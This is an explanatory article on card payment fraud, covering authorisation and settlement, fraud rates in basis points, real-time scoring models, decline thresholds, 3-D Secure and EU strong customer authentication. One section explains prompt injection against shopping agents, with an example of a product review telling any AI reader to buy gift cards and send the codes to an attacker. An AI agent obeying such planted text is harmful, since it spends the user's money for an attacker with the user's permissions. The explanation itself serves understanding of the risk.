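# Card fraud detection, reversible payments, and whether a hijacked AI agent's actions can be reversed

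## How a card payment works and how its fraud is measured

Payment card fraud is the use of a card or its details to take money or goods without the account holder's permission. Banks and card companies screen payments with statistical models, which miss some fraud. Cards remain usable because the losses are a few hundredths of one percent of spending and because banks can reverse many disputed payments or charge them to someone else. Software companies are now letting AI systems handle purchases, emails, files and much else, and attackers can sometimes take over these systems. Whether people could accept imperfect protection there too depends on how far losses can be kept similarly small and harmful actions can be reversed or their costs charged to someone else.

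### From checkout to settlement

Take a shopper who buys an £80 pair of boots from an online shop on a Monday evening. Five parties have a hand in the purchase. The shopper is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the shopper the card and that approves or declines each payment, while the acquirer is the bank or processor that accepts card payments for the merchant. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects issuers with acquirers and writes the rules for disputes. (American Express often does the work of both network and issuer, but the steps are much the same.)

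The payment begins with authorisation. The shopper types in the card number, expiry date and security code, and the shop's payment page sends them to the acquirer with the amount and some details about the shop. The acquirer forwards the request to the network, which identifies the issuer from the first digits of the card number. The issuer checks that the account is open and has the money or credit to cover £80, runs the payment through a fraud model, and may ask the shopper for further proof of identity. Its answer goes back along the same route, usually within a couple of seconds. If the issuer approves the payment, it sets aside £80 of the shopper's balance, but no money leaves the bank yet.

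The shop claims the money in a second step, called capture, by telling the acquirer to collect the approved amount. Online shops commonly wait until they ship the goods, so capture might happen on Wednesday. If the boots are out of stock, the shop can skip capture, and the issuer releases its hold on the £80 after some days.

Clearing follows, usually overnight. The acquirer sends the network a file of the day's captured payments, the network sorts them by issuer and works out the fees and what each bank owes, and the issuer turns the pending entry on the shopper's account into a charge. Settlement is the last step, when the issuer pays and the acquirer credits the shop with the £80 less its fees. The shop may have its money on Thursday or Friday. A credit-card customer does not pay the issuer until the bill falls due, often weeks later. Even after settlement, a dispute can lead to a chargeback,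 which takes the money back from the merchant's side.

In the days between approval and final payment, a merchant who doubts an order can cancel it before capture, and the issuer can phone the customer. The merchant can also hold boots in a warehouse while checking the order, but a gift-card code may reach the buyer within seconds of approval, and reversing the payment later will not recover the code's value if the buyer has already spent it.

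### Kinds of fraud

Buying the boots online is a card-not-present purchase, meaning the merchant never handles the card and has only the details the buyer typed. In a card-present purchase, the buyer taps or inserts the card, or taps a phone that holds it, at a terminal. The chip then produces a code that works only for that payment, whereas anyone who has copied a card number can type it into a web page.

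Most card fraud has therefore moved online. In the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), remote payments made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 and about 83% of card fraud, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Most of the report's totals exclude Liechtenstein. Fraud made up 0.091% of remote card spending and 0.007% of other card spending, a thirteenfold difference. In Britain, card-not-present fraud accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million that criminals took through cards in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which the banking trade body UK Finance compiles from its members' returns.

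The categories don't always show how the criminal used the card. UK Finance files a purchase under "lost and stolen" if the criminal used a lost or stolen card, even when the purchase was remote. In Australia, *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) counts fraudulent card applications as card-present fraud, wherever the criminal then spent the money.

A second distinction is whether the account holder authorised the payment. An unauthorised payment is one that the account holder did not make or permit, such as when a thief buys boots with someone else's card number. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money, for instance by posing as a solicitor awaiting a house deposit. These payments usually go by bank transfer. APP fraud is much rarer than card fraud, but its average loss is much larger. UK Finance recorded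 248,070 cases in 2025 with losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 a case, compared with 3.78 million cases of card fraud at an average of £158.

Both authorised and unauthorised fraud can involve deception. British criminals now commonly talk customers into reading out the one-time passcode that a bank sends to confirm an online purchase. Because the criminal then makes the payment, UK Finance classes it as unauthorised. The EBA and ECB acknowledge that a payment may pass every identity check without the payer having legally authorised it, so they also sort fraud by method. "Manipulation of the payer", in which the fraudster gets the victim to start the payment, accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, but only about 9% of the value of remote card fraud.

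### The basis point

Analysts measure card fraud as a share of spending. The share is small, so they state it in basis points. One basis point is 0.01 percent, or one cent of fraud per 100 dollars spent.

The usual global figure for card fraud comes from the Nilson Report, a trade publication on the card industry. Its *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) gives losses of $33.41 billion for 2024 on card volume of $51.920 trillion. Dividing losses by volume gives a rate of 0.0643%, or about five pence on an £80 purchase. That is 6.43 basis points, compared with 6.58 basis points in 2023.

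The United States had 26.31% of the world's card volume and 41.87% of the fraud losses, a loss rate of about 10 basis points, compared with about 5 in the rest of the world. Nilson Report attributes the higher US rate partly to the country's heavy use of online shopping.

Card fraud rates elsewhere are of the same order of magnitude. The EBA and ECB put card fraud in the EEA at 0.033% of spending in 2024, or 3.3 basis points. *Fraud Statistics Jul 24*, from AusPayNet, the Australian payments industry's self-regulatory body, gives A$854 million of fraud on A$1.189 trillion of spending in the year to June 2025, or 71.8 cents per 1,000 dollars (7.2 basis points). UK Finance gives a fraud-to-turnover ratio of 0.057 for 2025 without a unit, but the figure makes sense only as a percentage, which is 5.7 basis points.

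| Source and area | Period | Basis points | Treatment of cash withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilson Report, world | 2024 | 6.4 | In both losses and volume |
| EBA and ECB, EEA | 2024 | 3.3 | Separate rate of 1.0 |
| AusPayNet, Australia | Year to June 2025 | 7.2 | Fraud at cash machines included |
| UK Finance, United Kingdom | 2025 | 5.7 | Fraud at cash machines included |

### Why the rates are not like for like

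These numbers come from different sources, which is one reason not to conclude that Australian cards are twice as dangerous as European ones. European payment providers must by law file fraud returns, and the EEA rate is measured from the issuer's side, so it covers cards from EEA banks wherever they are used. The Nilson Report surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and other card businesses, and its *Issue 1298* (2025) lists the losses of merchants and acquirers as well as those of issuers. A loss that a merchant absorbs without involving the issuer might therefore be included in the global figure but not in the European one.

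*Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (Nilson Report, 2025) includes withdrawals and cash advances in its volume along with purchases, whereas the EBA and ECB report withdrawals separately, with a fraud rate of 0.010%. Combining withdrawals with card payments, using the euro totals and rates the EBA and ECB report, lowers the EEA fraud rate from 3.3 to roughly 2.7 basis points. Treating cash the same way in both series therefore widens the gap between them.

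The fraud rate also depends on which twelve months it covers. AusPayNet's *Australian Payment Fraud 2025* (2025) puts the Australian rate at 78.8 cents per 1,000 dollars for calendar 2024, against 71.8 for the year to June 2025. The second figure is about 9% lower, even though the two periods share six months.

The largest differences come from the definition of a loss. UK Finance reports gross losses, which include money that a bank later recovers. For cards in 2024, the EBA and ECB report €1.294 billion of fraudulent payments and €1.329 billion of losses. Timing may explain why the losses are larger, since providers report a loss for the period in which they enter it in their books, which may differ from the period when the fraud occurred.

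Australia is a starker case. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026) estimates from a survey of the public that card fraud cost A$2.2 billion in 2024–25, more than two and a half times the industry's figure. Banks and card issuers fully reimbursed 72% of the victims, and Broker News' *Card fraud surges as one in seven Australians hit by personal fraud* puts individuals' net loss at about A$350 million. As shares of the same A$1.189 trillion of spending, the survey estimate is about 18.5 basis points, the industry figure 7.2, and individuals' losses after reimbursement 2.9. A bank or a merchant has usually borne the reimbursed losses. It is unclear why the survey and industry figures differ so much. People may well report incidents that never entered a bank's fraud records, and any survey estimate carries some error.

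Even two series for the same country and year can disagree. *The Story in Basis Points*, by FICO, a company that sells fraud-detection software, gives France 4.24 basis points for 2024, while the EBA and ECB give 5.7. For Spain, FICO's figure is 1.85 and theirs is 3.8, but for Denmark FICO's is higher, so no single correction would reconcile the two series. One can safely infer only the rough level of fraud, about 3 to 8 basis points in the industry's and regulators' headline figures, and the trend within a series whose definitions have stayed the same.

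Britain has such a series, running to 2025. Card fraud losses barely changed, from £618.1 million in 2016 to £594.9 million in 2025, but spending grew, so the ratio of losses to spending fell from 8.4 basis points to 5.7. The number of cases doubled over the same period, from 1.82 million to 3.78 million. The rate can therefore fall while more people find strange charges on their statements.

Other figures for 2025 are less complete. FICO reports that fraud rose to 4.74 basis points in France and fell to 3.43 in Denmark, and its *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High* puts European losses at a record €1,692 million. The latest joint EBA and ECB report, from December 2025, covers data only up to the end of 2024. In January 2026, the Nilson Report said it expected the global rate to have fallen again in 2025, but a June 2026 *Washington Post* article reproduced in Nilson Report's *News & Events* still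 cites the 2024 total as the latest.

A rate in basis points also doesn't show how often fraud happens or how much of it is stopped. Fraudsters made 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments on EEA cards in 2024, or about one in 6,500. The average fraudulent payment was €76, compared with €36 for all payments. UK Finance says the industry stopped a further £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025. If that estimate is right, criminals stole about 31% of what they attempted to steal. The fraud rate is low mainly because nearly all card spending is legitimate. Even without screening, the rate would have been under 20 basis points.

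### Agents and prompt injection

Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) lists the autonomous buying agents that cardholders have begun to set up among the new influences on card fraud. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by buying, sending messages or changing files. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes out which tool to use and how, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

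A web page or email that an agent retrieves reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish content it should only read from instructions it should follow. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent reads, making the agent do something its user did not ask for. For example, the shopper might send an agent to find the boots, and a product review might contain instructions for any AI reader to buy gift cards and post the codes to a certain address. An agent that complies is a hijacked agent, which means it carries out an attacker's instructions with its user's permissions.

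Those permissions may extend well beyond the card. The same agent might be able to delete the shopper's files or forward private letters. Unlike card payments, these actions don't need an issuer's approval or take days to settle. Card payments are allowed even though screening misses some fraud. Could agents be allowed to act on similar terms?

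## Scoring each transaction for fraud in real time

When the shopper clicks "buy", the companies handling the £80 payment have a fraction of a second to estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent. Their software turns the payment into a list of numbers and combines them into a score. Someone must choose the cutoff score for refusing a payment, and any cutoff that allows some payments will let some fraud through.

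### From the authorisation message to a decision

The authorisation message is short. Sample records in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Visa's research arm, include the time, card number, issuing bank, type of card, merchant and amount. *TransactionGPT* (2025), another Visa paper, reports 10 to 20 basic fields per payment. An £80 payment to a shoe shop looks much the same in these fields whether the cardholder or a thief made it.

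Fraud mostly shows up as a break from the cardholder's habits, so the software also computes features, many of which compare the payment with earlier ones. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used features such as the total a card had spent in the same country over the previous 24 hours. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system with 87 features at an unnamed European bank. Some describe the payment itself, including its amount and the merchant's line of business. Others show how far the purchase is from the cardholder's home region, whether the device is familiar, and how the number of payments in the past hour, day and week compares with the card's usual pattern.

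Up to three companies may score the same payment, each using a different history. The shop's payment processor can score it first. It has the buyer's email and internet address, and the card's history at the processor's other merchants. *How we built it*, by an engineer at the payment processor Stripe, mentions more than 1,000 characteristics, including how many cards people have used from the same internet address.

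The card network scores the transaction next, using records of the card's purchases at every merchant on its system. According to PaymentsJournal, Visa's scoring service checks more than 500 risk attributes, such as whether the account has bought from that merchant before, and Visa says the service uses two years of account history. The issuer can then combine Visa's score with its own model and with fixed rules, such as declining any purchase above a certain amount from a country where the customer has never shopped. If the issuer's systems are down, Visa can decide for the issuer. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detectors for AI agents that spend money, attributes the advantage of card scoring to this history across many merchants rather than to the algorithm.

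All of this has to happen in a fraction of a second. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Ant International, a payments company, which allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process. Fetching the histories of the user, card and device takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model takes another 47 on average and no more than about 80 in 99% of cases, and then a set of rules turns the score into a decision. The system works out each user's connections to others beforehand and only looks them up during the transaction. The European bank allows 200 milliseconds, and Stripe says it needs less than 100.

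The issuer can approve the payment, decline it, ask the shopper to prove who they are, or pass the case to a human analyst. Analysts can't work at checkout speed, so much of their work concerns payments that have already gone through. A fraudster who gets one payment approved often has time for several more. Nguyen and colleagues studied data from a large payment company and found that only 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Over 90% of the accounts had at least one more payment within that day.

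### The models behind the score

Many operators use gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the card has made more than five payments in the past hour, with a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors the earlier ones left. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), 500 such trees running on a laptop scored each payment in three to five millionths of a second, although the test used public datasets rather than live payments.

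Boosted trees rely on people to devise useful features, whereas sequence models extract patterns directly from a card's payments in order. Nguyen and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, which processes payments one at a time and carries a summary forward. On more than 30 million real payments, a version that also used payments made after the suspicious one did better than the usual version, which uses only earlier ones. That version can help analysts review payments afterward, but it can't be used at checkout because the later payments haven't happened yet.

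Graph models also use the links between accounts. For example, a customer's own history can look ordinary even though ten other accounts with fraud on them have used the same device.

The newest systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Engineers first train a model on huge numbers of payment histories that aren't labelled for fraud, for example to predict the next merchant and amount. They then adapt it to detect fraud. Yeh and colleagues trained theirs on about six billion Visa payments from 30 million cardholders and report that it was 111% better at detecting abnormal behaviour than Visa's existing system. However, they measured this on past data with an undisclosed in-house metric, and the model was not yet fully in use. *TransactionGPT* reports a 22% gain over one of Visa's production models. Revolut, a British financial technology company, has trained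 a similar model on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE* (2026).

Stripe's results concern card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to find the ones that work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with a Stripe executive, reports that the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. The Stack reports a 64% improvement for large businesses, which seems to be the same result, since 97 is 64% more than 59.

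All these figures come from the companies that built the models. Ant International, which also built the models it tested, ran the most informative test, using random assignment and live payments. From June to October 2026, it randomly divided about 28 million payments among boosted trees, an older neural network and its new transformer, each of which could intervene on 0.5% of payments. Han and colleagues report that chargebacks, as a share of spending, were 37.7% lower with the transformer than with the boosted trees.

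In one part of the business, the company had all three models score payments for eight weeks without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the transformer scored highest contained 29.8% of all the payments later confirmed as risky, compared with 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for the trees.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), by the same group, reports identical results for what seems to be a much smaller model that uses only payment histories. The two papers therefore describe one experiment, and it is unclear which design produced the gain. When the models in that part of the business began to block payments, the transformer's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the boosted trees', but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 42%. Some of the difference may also come from the data, because in the group's offline tests the boosted trees used risk indicators that the company had built up over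 several years, rather than the payment histories themselves.

Public benchmarks make the task look much easier. On a synthetic dataset from IBM, Ant's transformer caught 83% of fraud within the same 0.5% share of payments. Live customers are harder to score, partly because many are new. *TRIDENT-Seq* found that 77% of payments in the part of the business described above had no history.

### Where to set the threshold

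Suppose the model gives a reliable probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. Let *L* be the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and let *M* be the value it loses by declining a genuine one. Approving the payment has an expected cost of *pL*. Declining it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*M*, because declining does harm only if the payment was genuine. Declining is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or equivalently *p* > *M*/(*L* + *M*).

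With *L* at $120 and *M* at $10, the threshold is 10/130, or 7.7%, so the bank should approve a payment that has a one-in-fifteen chance of being fraudulent. It is worth refusing up to 12 genuine payments to stop one fraudulent payment.

The right threshold depends on whose costs go into the formula. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) takes the issuer's side. It assumes that half of wrongly declined sales never go through on the card, and that each lost sale costs the issuer a fee of 1.75%. On a €100 purchase, this comes to about €0.88. If the issuer also had to bear the full €100 when it approved a fraud, its threshold would be only 0.9%. Now take a shop that paid €70 for the goods. It loses €30 of profit on a declined sale and €70 of stock on a fraudulent one, so its threshold would be 30%. The issuer would refuse many payments that the shop would gladly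 accept. (The issuer's sum is too narrow, though, because it leaves out customers who stop using the card altogether.)

The formula also needs a true probability, which many models don't produce. Fraud is so rare that engineers often train a model as if fraudulent and genuine payments were equally common, as Ant's team did. This inflates the scores. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with a 7.7% chance of fraud should get a score of about 99% from such a model. Unless someone converts the scores back to true probabilities, they are good only for ranking payments.

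One way round this is to fix the number of interventions instead. Ant's models can act on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) starts from an acceptable rate of false alarms and keeps recalculating the cut-off from recent scores to hold that rate steady as customers' habits change. Both methods are easy to run, but choosing either limit still depends on a judgement about *L* and *M*.

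### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms, because genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments. It flags 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 genuine ones, so only 13.8% of its 5,795 alerts are correct.

When fraud is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts. At the European rate of about one fraudulent payment in 6,500, the same model would catch about 123 frauds per million payments and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alert in 42 would be for an actual fraud. The European bank described above handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent. This model would give it nearly 24,000 alerts a day, far too many for analysts to examine one by one.

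A false decline happens when a bank refuses a legitimate payment because of a false alarm. Little public data exists on how often this happens. Stripe says that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so it blocks about as many legitimate payments as there are fraudulent ones.

*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) provides rare evidence of how many genuine payments a company would lose by refusing every suspicious one. Over three months, a large international app flagged 12,474 payments and asked the customers to verify their cards. Customers passed the check on 7,612 of these payments, and only 12 of those led to chargebacks. Some victims may never have reported the fraud, but at least 60% of the flagged payments seem to have been genuine. The app's data don't show how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were also genuine.

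Evidence on the cost of false declines is weaker still. Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* claims that false declines cost many businesses as much as fraud does, but Stripe sells software intended to reduce them. The 2017 costing above is based on the assumption that half of refused sales go elsewhere. A serious estimate would require following refused customers to find out whether they tried again, switched cards or stopped buying from the shop, and the company that refused the payment usually can't see most of this.

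### Delayed and missing answers

To train a model or check its accuracy, a company needs labels, which record whether each past payment was fraudulent. Most labels come from cardholders' disputes, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). Some labels are wrong because some victims never notice the fraud and some customers dispute payments that were not fraudulent.

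Disputes also arrive late. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat described a model built on 31 December. His team trained it on payments up to the end of September and tested it on those from October, leaving 60 days for cardholders to check their statements and complain. The model therefore went into use with no information about the newest kinds of fraud. Ant's experiment has a similar gap, since the company stopped counting chargebacks 11 days after the last payments in the blocking stage.

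Analysts' findings arrive sooner but cover only the payments the system flagged. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore trains one model on analysts' recent findings and another on older, more complete labels, and takes a weighted average of their scores.

Payments that the company declined are a harder problem, because nobody can dispute a payment that never happened. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes outdated estimates of a model's accuracy from biased ones. The company's estimate is only out of date if the delay in learning outcomes is unrelated to the model's decisions and to whether a payment was fraudulent. When the model's decisions determine which outcomes become known, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it.

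Manapat described a team that trained a second model a year after its first went live, using the same method. The second model performed much worse. Fraudsters had probably changed their methods somewhat, but he thought this could not explain so large a drop. The main problem was that the first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud all year, so the second had few examples of it to learn from.

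His remedy was to let some suspicious payments through on purpose. Suppose 100,000 of a million payments score above the cut-off, and the company approves a random 5% of them. If 4,000 of those 5,000 payments prove fraudulent, each stands for 20 similar ones, which implies about 80,000 frauds in the high-scoring group. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the cut-off, the model is catching about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. (Manapat made up these numbers, which assume far more fraud than companies really face.)

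A company can make the experiment cheaper by letting through more of the borderline payments and very few of those with the highest scores. A payment that had a one-in-100 chance of getting through then counts as 100 payments. Manapat imagined a risk team allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for this purpose. A company that accepts no such losses will find it hard to tell how many genuine customers it is turning away.

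### Why the cheapest fraud rate is above zero

The table uses the costs and fraud rate above to compare looser and stricter policies. The 80% and 0.5% in the third row come from the earlier example. The figures in the second and fourth rows are invented to illustrate the same kind of model with a looser and a stricter cut-off, respectively.

| Policy, per million payments | Frauds approved | Genuine payments declined | Cost of fraud | Cost of false declines | Total cost |
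|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 0 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Catch 60%, wrongly flag 0.1% | 400 | 999 | $48,000 | $9,990 | $57,990 |
| Catch 80%, wrongly flag 0.5% | 200 | 4,995 | $24,000 | $49,950 | $73,950 |
| Catch 95%, wrongly flag 3% | 50 | 29,970 | $6,000 | $299,700 | $305,700 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 999,000 | $0 | $9,990,000 | $9,990,000 |

The cheapest policy here lets through 400 of the 1,000 frauds. Tightening it to catch 80% would stop another 200 and save $24,000, but it would also refuse 3,996 more genuine payments, at a cost of $39,960. Only 4.8% of the additional payments refused would be fraudulent, below the 7.7% needed to break even. These extra refusals aren't worth making, even though 13.8% of all refusals under the 80% policy would be correct.

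A better model would lower the cost of every policy between approving all payments and refusing all of them, and the cheapest policy might then let through less fraud. It would still let some through unless the model could separate fraudulent payments from genuine ones almost perfectly, because the last few frauds look so much like ordinary purchases that stopping them means refusing many honest customers.

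This tolerance for fraud depends on each loss being small. If an approved fraud cost $2,000 instead of $120, the policy that catches 95% would be the cheapest of the five. If it cost more than about $194,000, declining every payment would be cheapest.

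## When the cardholder is asked to prove who they are

Instead of approving or declining a payment it doubts, an issuer can ask the cardholder to prove who they are, which most honest customers can do and most thieves can't. For online purchases, the request usually goes through 3-D Secure, a protocol that lets the issuer assess the cardholder and challenge them if needed. European law requires this proof by default for electronic payments, but lets payment companies with low fraud rates skip it more often.

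### How 3-D Secure works

In the current version, 3-D Secure 2, authentication normally comes just before authorisation. When the shopper clicks "buy" on the £80 boots, software acting for the shop sends an authentication request through the card network to the issuer's access control server, which decides whether to accept the buyer as the cardholder. The request describes the purchase and can include the delivery address and details of the buyer's phone or computer. EMVCo, the industry body that maintains 3-D Secure, reports in *Optimising Online Payment Authentication with EMV 3-D Secure* that the standard defines over a hundred data elements. The authorisation message that follows has far fewer fields, so the authentication request gives the issuer much information about the purchase that it would not otherwise have.

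The issuer's server uses this information to estimate the risk. According to the software company ASEE, the payment can then pass without friction, go to a challenge or fail. The shop's side can suggest one of these routes, but the issuer chooses. If the payment passes without friction, the shopper may notice only a short pause while the issuer sends back proof of authentication, which the shop attaches to its authorisation request.

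In a challenge, the shop's page opens a window that the issuer controls. The shopper might type a one-time passcode there, or approve the purchase in their banking app. The payment technology company Verifone explains that app approval happens outside 3-D Secure. The issuer sends a notification to the shopper's phone, and the protocol resumes once the shopper has responded. The issuer's server then reports the result to the shop's server, which acknowledges it, and the shop can ask for authorisation. The issuer may still decline the payment, for example because the account has too little money.

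The shop learns whether the authentication succeeded, but not the passcode or the reasons for the issuer's decision. A criminal who breaks into the shop's database can't find the passcode there. If authentication succeeds, the issuer usually bears the cost of any fraud instead of the shop, so the shop has a reason to ask for authentication even when it trusts the buyer.

### When a challenge is worth the trouble

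Some genuine buyers give up when challenged. The text message may come late, the phone may be in another room, or the customer may have forgotten a password. The costs from the last section show when the risk of losing them is worth taking. Let *p* again be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss on an approved fraud and *M* the value lost when a genuine sale falls through. If a challenge stops a share *s* of fraud and drives away a share *a* of genuine buyers, it has a lower expected cost than simply approving the payment when

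*psL* > (1 − *p*)*aM*, or equivalently *p* > *aM*/(*sL* + *aM*).

If *L* stays at $120 and *M* at $10, and a challenge stops 90% of fraud but loses 5% of genuine buyers, challenging a payment costs the issuer less than approving it when the chance of fraud is above 0.46%, or about one in 217. Declining the payment costs less than challenging it only when that chance is above 44%. If the issuer could only approve or decline, declining would cost less above 7.7%.

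The result depends heavily on how many buyers give up. If 20% give up, the issuer should start challenging at 1.8%. At the app company in the last section, customers did not pass the card check on 39% of flagged payments, although an unknown share of those customers were thieves.

Challenging every cardholder would be wasteful on these assumptions. About one remote card payment in 1,470 was fraudulent in the EEA in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. At that rate, challenging everyone would prevent about 7 cents of fraud per payment and lose about 50 cents of genuine sales. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of challenges, because the fraud rate reflects those issuers already carry out and would be higher without them.

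### How criminals get past a challenge

A passcode proves little if a criminal can obtain it. Malware on the customer's phone can read the text message containing the passcode, or the criminal can trick the mobile operator into moving the customer's number to the criminal's SIM card. A fake shop can ask for the passcode and enter it on a real shop's page within seconds. Often, as in the British cases described earlier, the criminal phones the customer and asks for it.

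When customers approve payments in a banking app, they have no code to read out to a scammer, but a scammer can still persuade them to tap "approve". The EBA (2025) warns that new types of fraud often involve manipulating legitimate users into authenticating payments. Similar scams are a bigger problem with bank transfers.

A criminal who tricks a cardholder into one approval can also make many payments. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026), which covers a report by the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, lists digital-wallet provisioning fraud as a current technique. The criminal tries to add a stolen card to a wallet on their own phone, the bank asks the cardholder to confirm, and the criminal talks the cardholder into doing so. The criminal can then pay in shops by tapping the phone, without deceiving the cardholder again.

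### The European rule

Under the European requirement, called strong customer authentication (SCA), the customer must supply independent factors from two of three categories: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. Factors are independent if a thief who obtains one does not also get the other. A passcode sent by text shows only that the customer has the phone, so it counts as one factor.

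For remote payments, the law adds dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to the amount and the payee. If the shopper authenticates an €80 payment for the boots, a criminal who captures the code can't use it to spend €800 at a gift-card site. But dynamic linking doesn't help if the criminal starts the €800 purchase and then asks the victim for the code the bank sends, unless the victim reads the details in the message and notices that something is wrong. Someone who uses a fingerprint to approve a purchase prepared by an AI agent would also have to read the details and notice any problem.

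The law also contains exemptions, which the EBA and ECB list. In person, they cover low-value contactless payments, and transport fares and parking fees paid at unattended terminals. Online, they cover small purchases, recurring payments and payments to payees the customer has put on a trusted list. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same provider are exempt, and so are corporate payments through secure systems. A provider that uses an exemption becomes liable for unauthorised payments.

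Some payments fall outside the rule altogether. A merchant can charge a monthly subscription without the customer's involvement, as long as the customer authenticated the original arrangement. SCA may also not apply when the shop's acquirer is outside the EEA.

### Skipping the challenge when fraud is low

Article 18 of the European technical standards, *Transaction risk analysis*, exempts remote payments that a provider considers low risk, subject to three conditions. The provider's fraud rate must not exceed a ceiling, the amount must not exceed the limit tied to that ceiling, and a real-time check must find no warning signs. The warning signs are unusual spending or behaviour, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer and a high-risk location for the payee.

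The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) gives the ceilings. The last column below shows each card ceiling multiplied by the largest purchase it allows.

| Largest exempt payment | Ceiling for cards (basis points) | Ceiling for credit transfers (basis points) | Expected fraud on the largest card purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 13 | 1.5 | €0.13 |
| €250 | 6 | 1 | €0.15 |
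| €500 | 1 | 0.5 | €0.05 |

The law thus ties the required security effort to a measured loss rate. A provider with a card fraud rate of 10 basis points may skip SCA on a low-risk €80 purchase but not on a €200 one. If it cuts its rate to 6 basis points, it may skip SCA on both. No provider can use this exemption above €500. The last column assumes that the purchase is as risky as the provider's average payment. Expected fraud is nearly the same at the first two limits but much lower at the third, so the law is stricter about large purchases than it would be if it kept expected fraud constant.

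According to Better Regulation's *Calculation of fraud rates*, which reproduces Article 19, the fraud rate includes both payments that customers authenticated and those under the exemptions for remote payments. If exempt payments have a higher fraud rate, a provider that exempts more of its payments raises its overall rate and risks losing the exemption. Suppose a provider handles €600 million of authenticated card payments with 4 basis points of fraud and €400 million of exempt ones with 9 basis points. It has €600,000 of fraud on €1 billion, or 6 basis points, and just qualifies for the €250 limit. If it exempted €100 million of the authenticated payments and the two fraud rates stayed the same, its overall rate would rise to 6.5 basis points and its limit would fall to €100.

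Either the issuer or the acquirer can apply the exemption. In answer to a question about the rule, the EBA confirmed that only the provider that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. The questioner's reason was that an issuer can't be expected to know an acquirer's fraud rate.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires providers to monitor their fraud at least quarterly. A provider that exceeds its ceiling for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption at that level until its fraud rate comes back down. Because the limit must be exceeded for two quarters, and cardholders can take weeks to report fraud, a provider may keep skipping challenges for months after criminals find a weakness.

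### What the fraud figures show

In 2024, customers completed strong customer authentication (SCA) for about 64% of electronic card payments in the EEA by value, but only 40% by number, according to the EBA and ECB. The difference comes mostly from small contactless payments in shops. Among remote card payments without SCA, 29% used the risk-analysis exemption and 22% were charges initiated by merchants. Providers reported another 26% as outside the SCA rule for other reasons. The EBA and ECB consider the 26% share high and want to investigate whether providers are applying the rule correctly.

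Their fraud rates by value for remote card payments without SCA, rounded to whole basis points, are as follows:

| Reason for not applying SCA | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction risk analysis | 9 | 8 |
| Low value | 10 | 11 |
| Trusted payee | 3 | 2 |
| Recurring payment | 14 | 13 |
| Secure corporate system | 0 | 2 |
| Initiated by the merchant | 15 | 12 |
| Other | 18 | 16 |

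The fraud rates of 8 and 9 basis points under the risk analysis exemption are surprisingly high for payments judged to be low risk. The rate for all remote card payments was 9.1 basis points, and that average includes payments to shops outside the EEA, where fraud is much more common. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may be targeting payments likely to qualify for an exemption. The fraud rate under the risk analysis exemption has fallen from 11 basis points in the second half of 2022. A rate above 6 basis points for exempt payments doesn't show that providers broke the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to their exempt and authenticated payments together.

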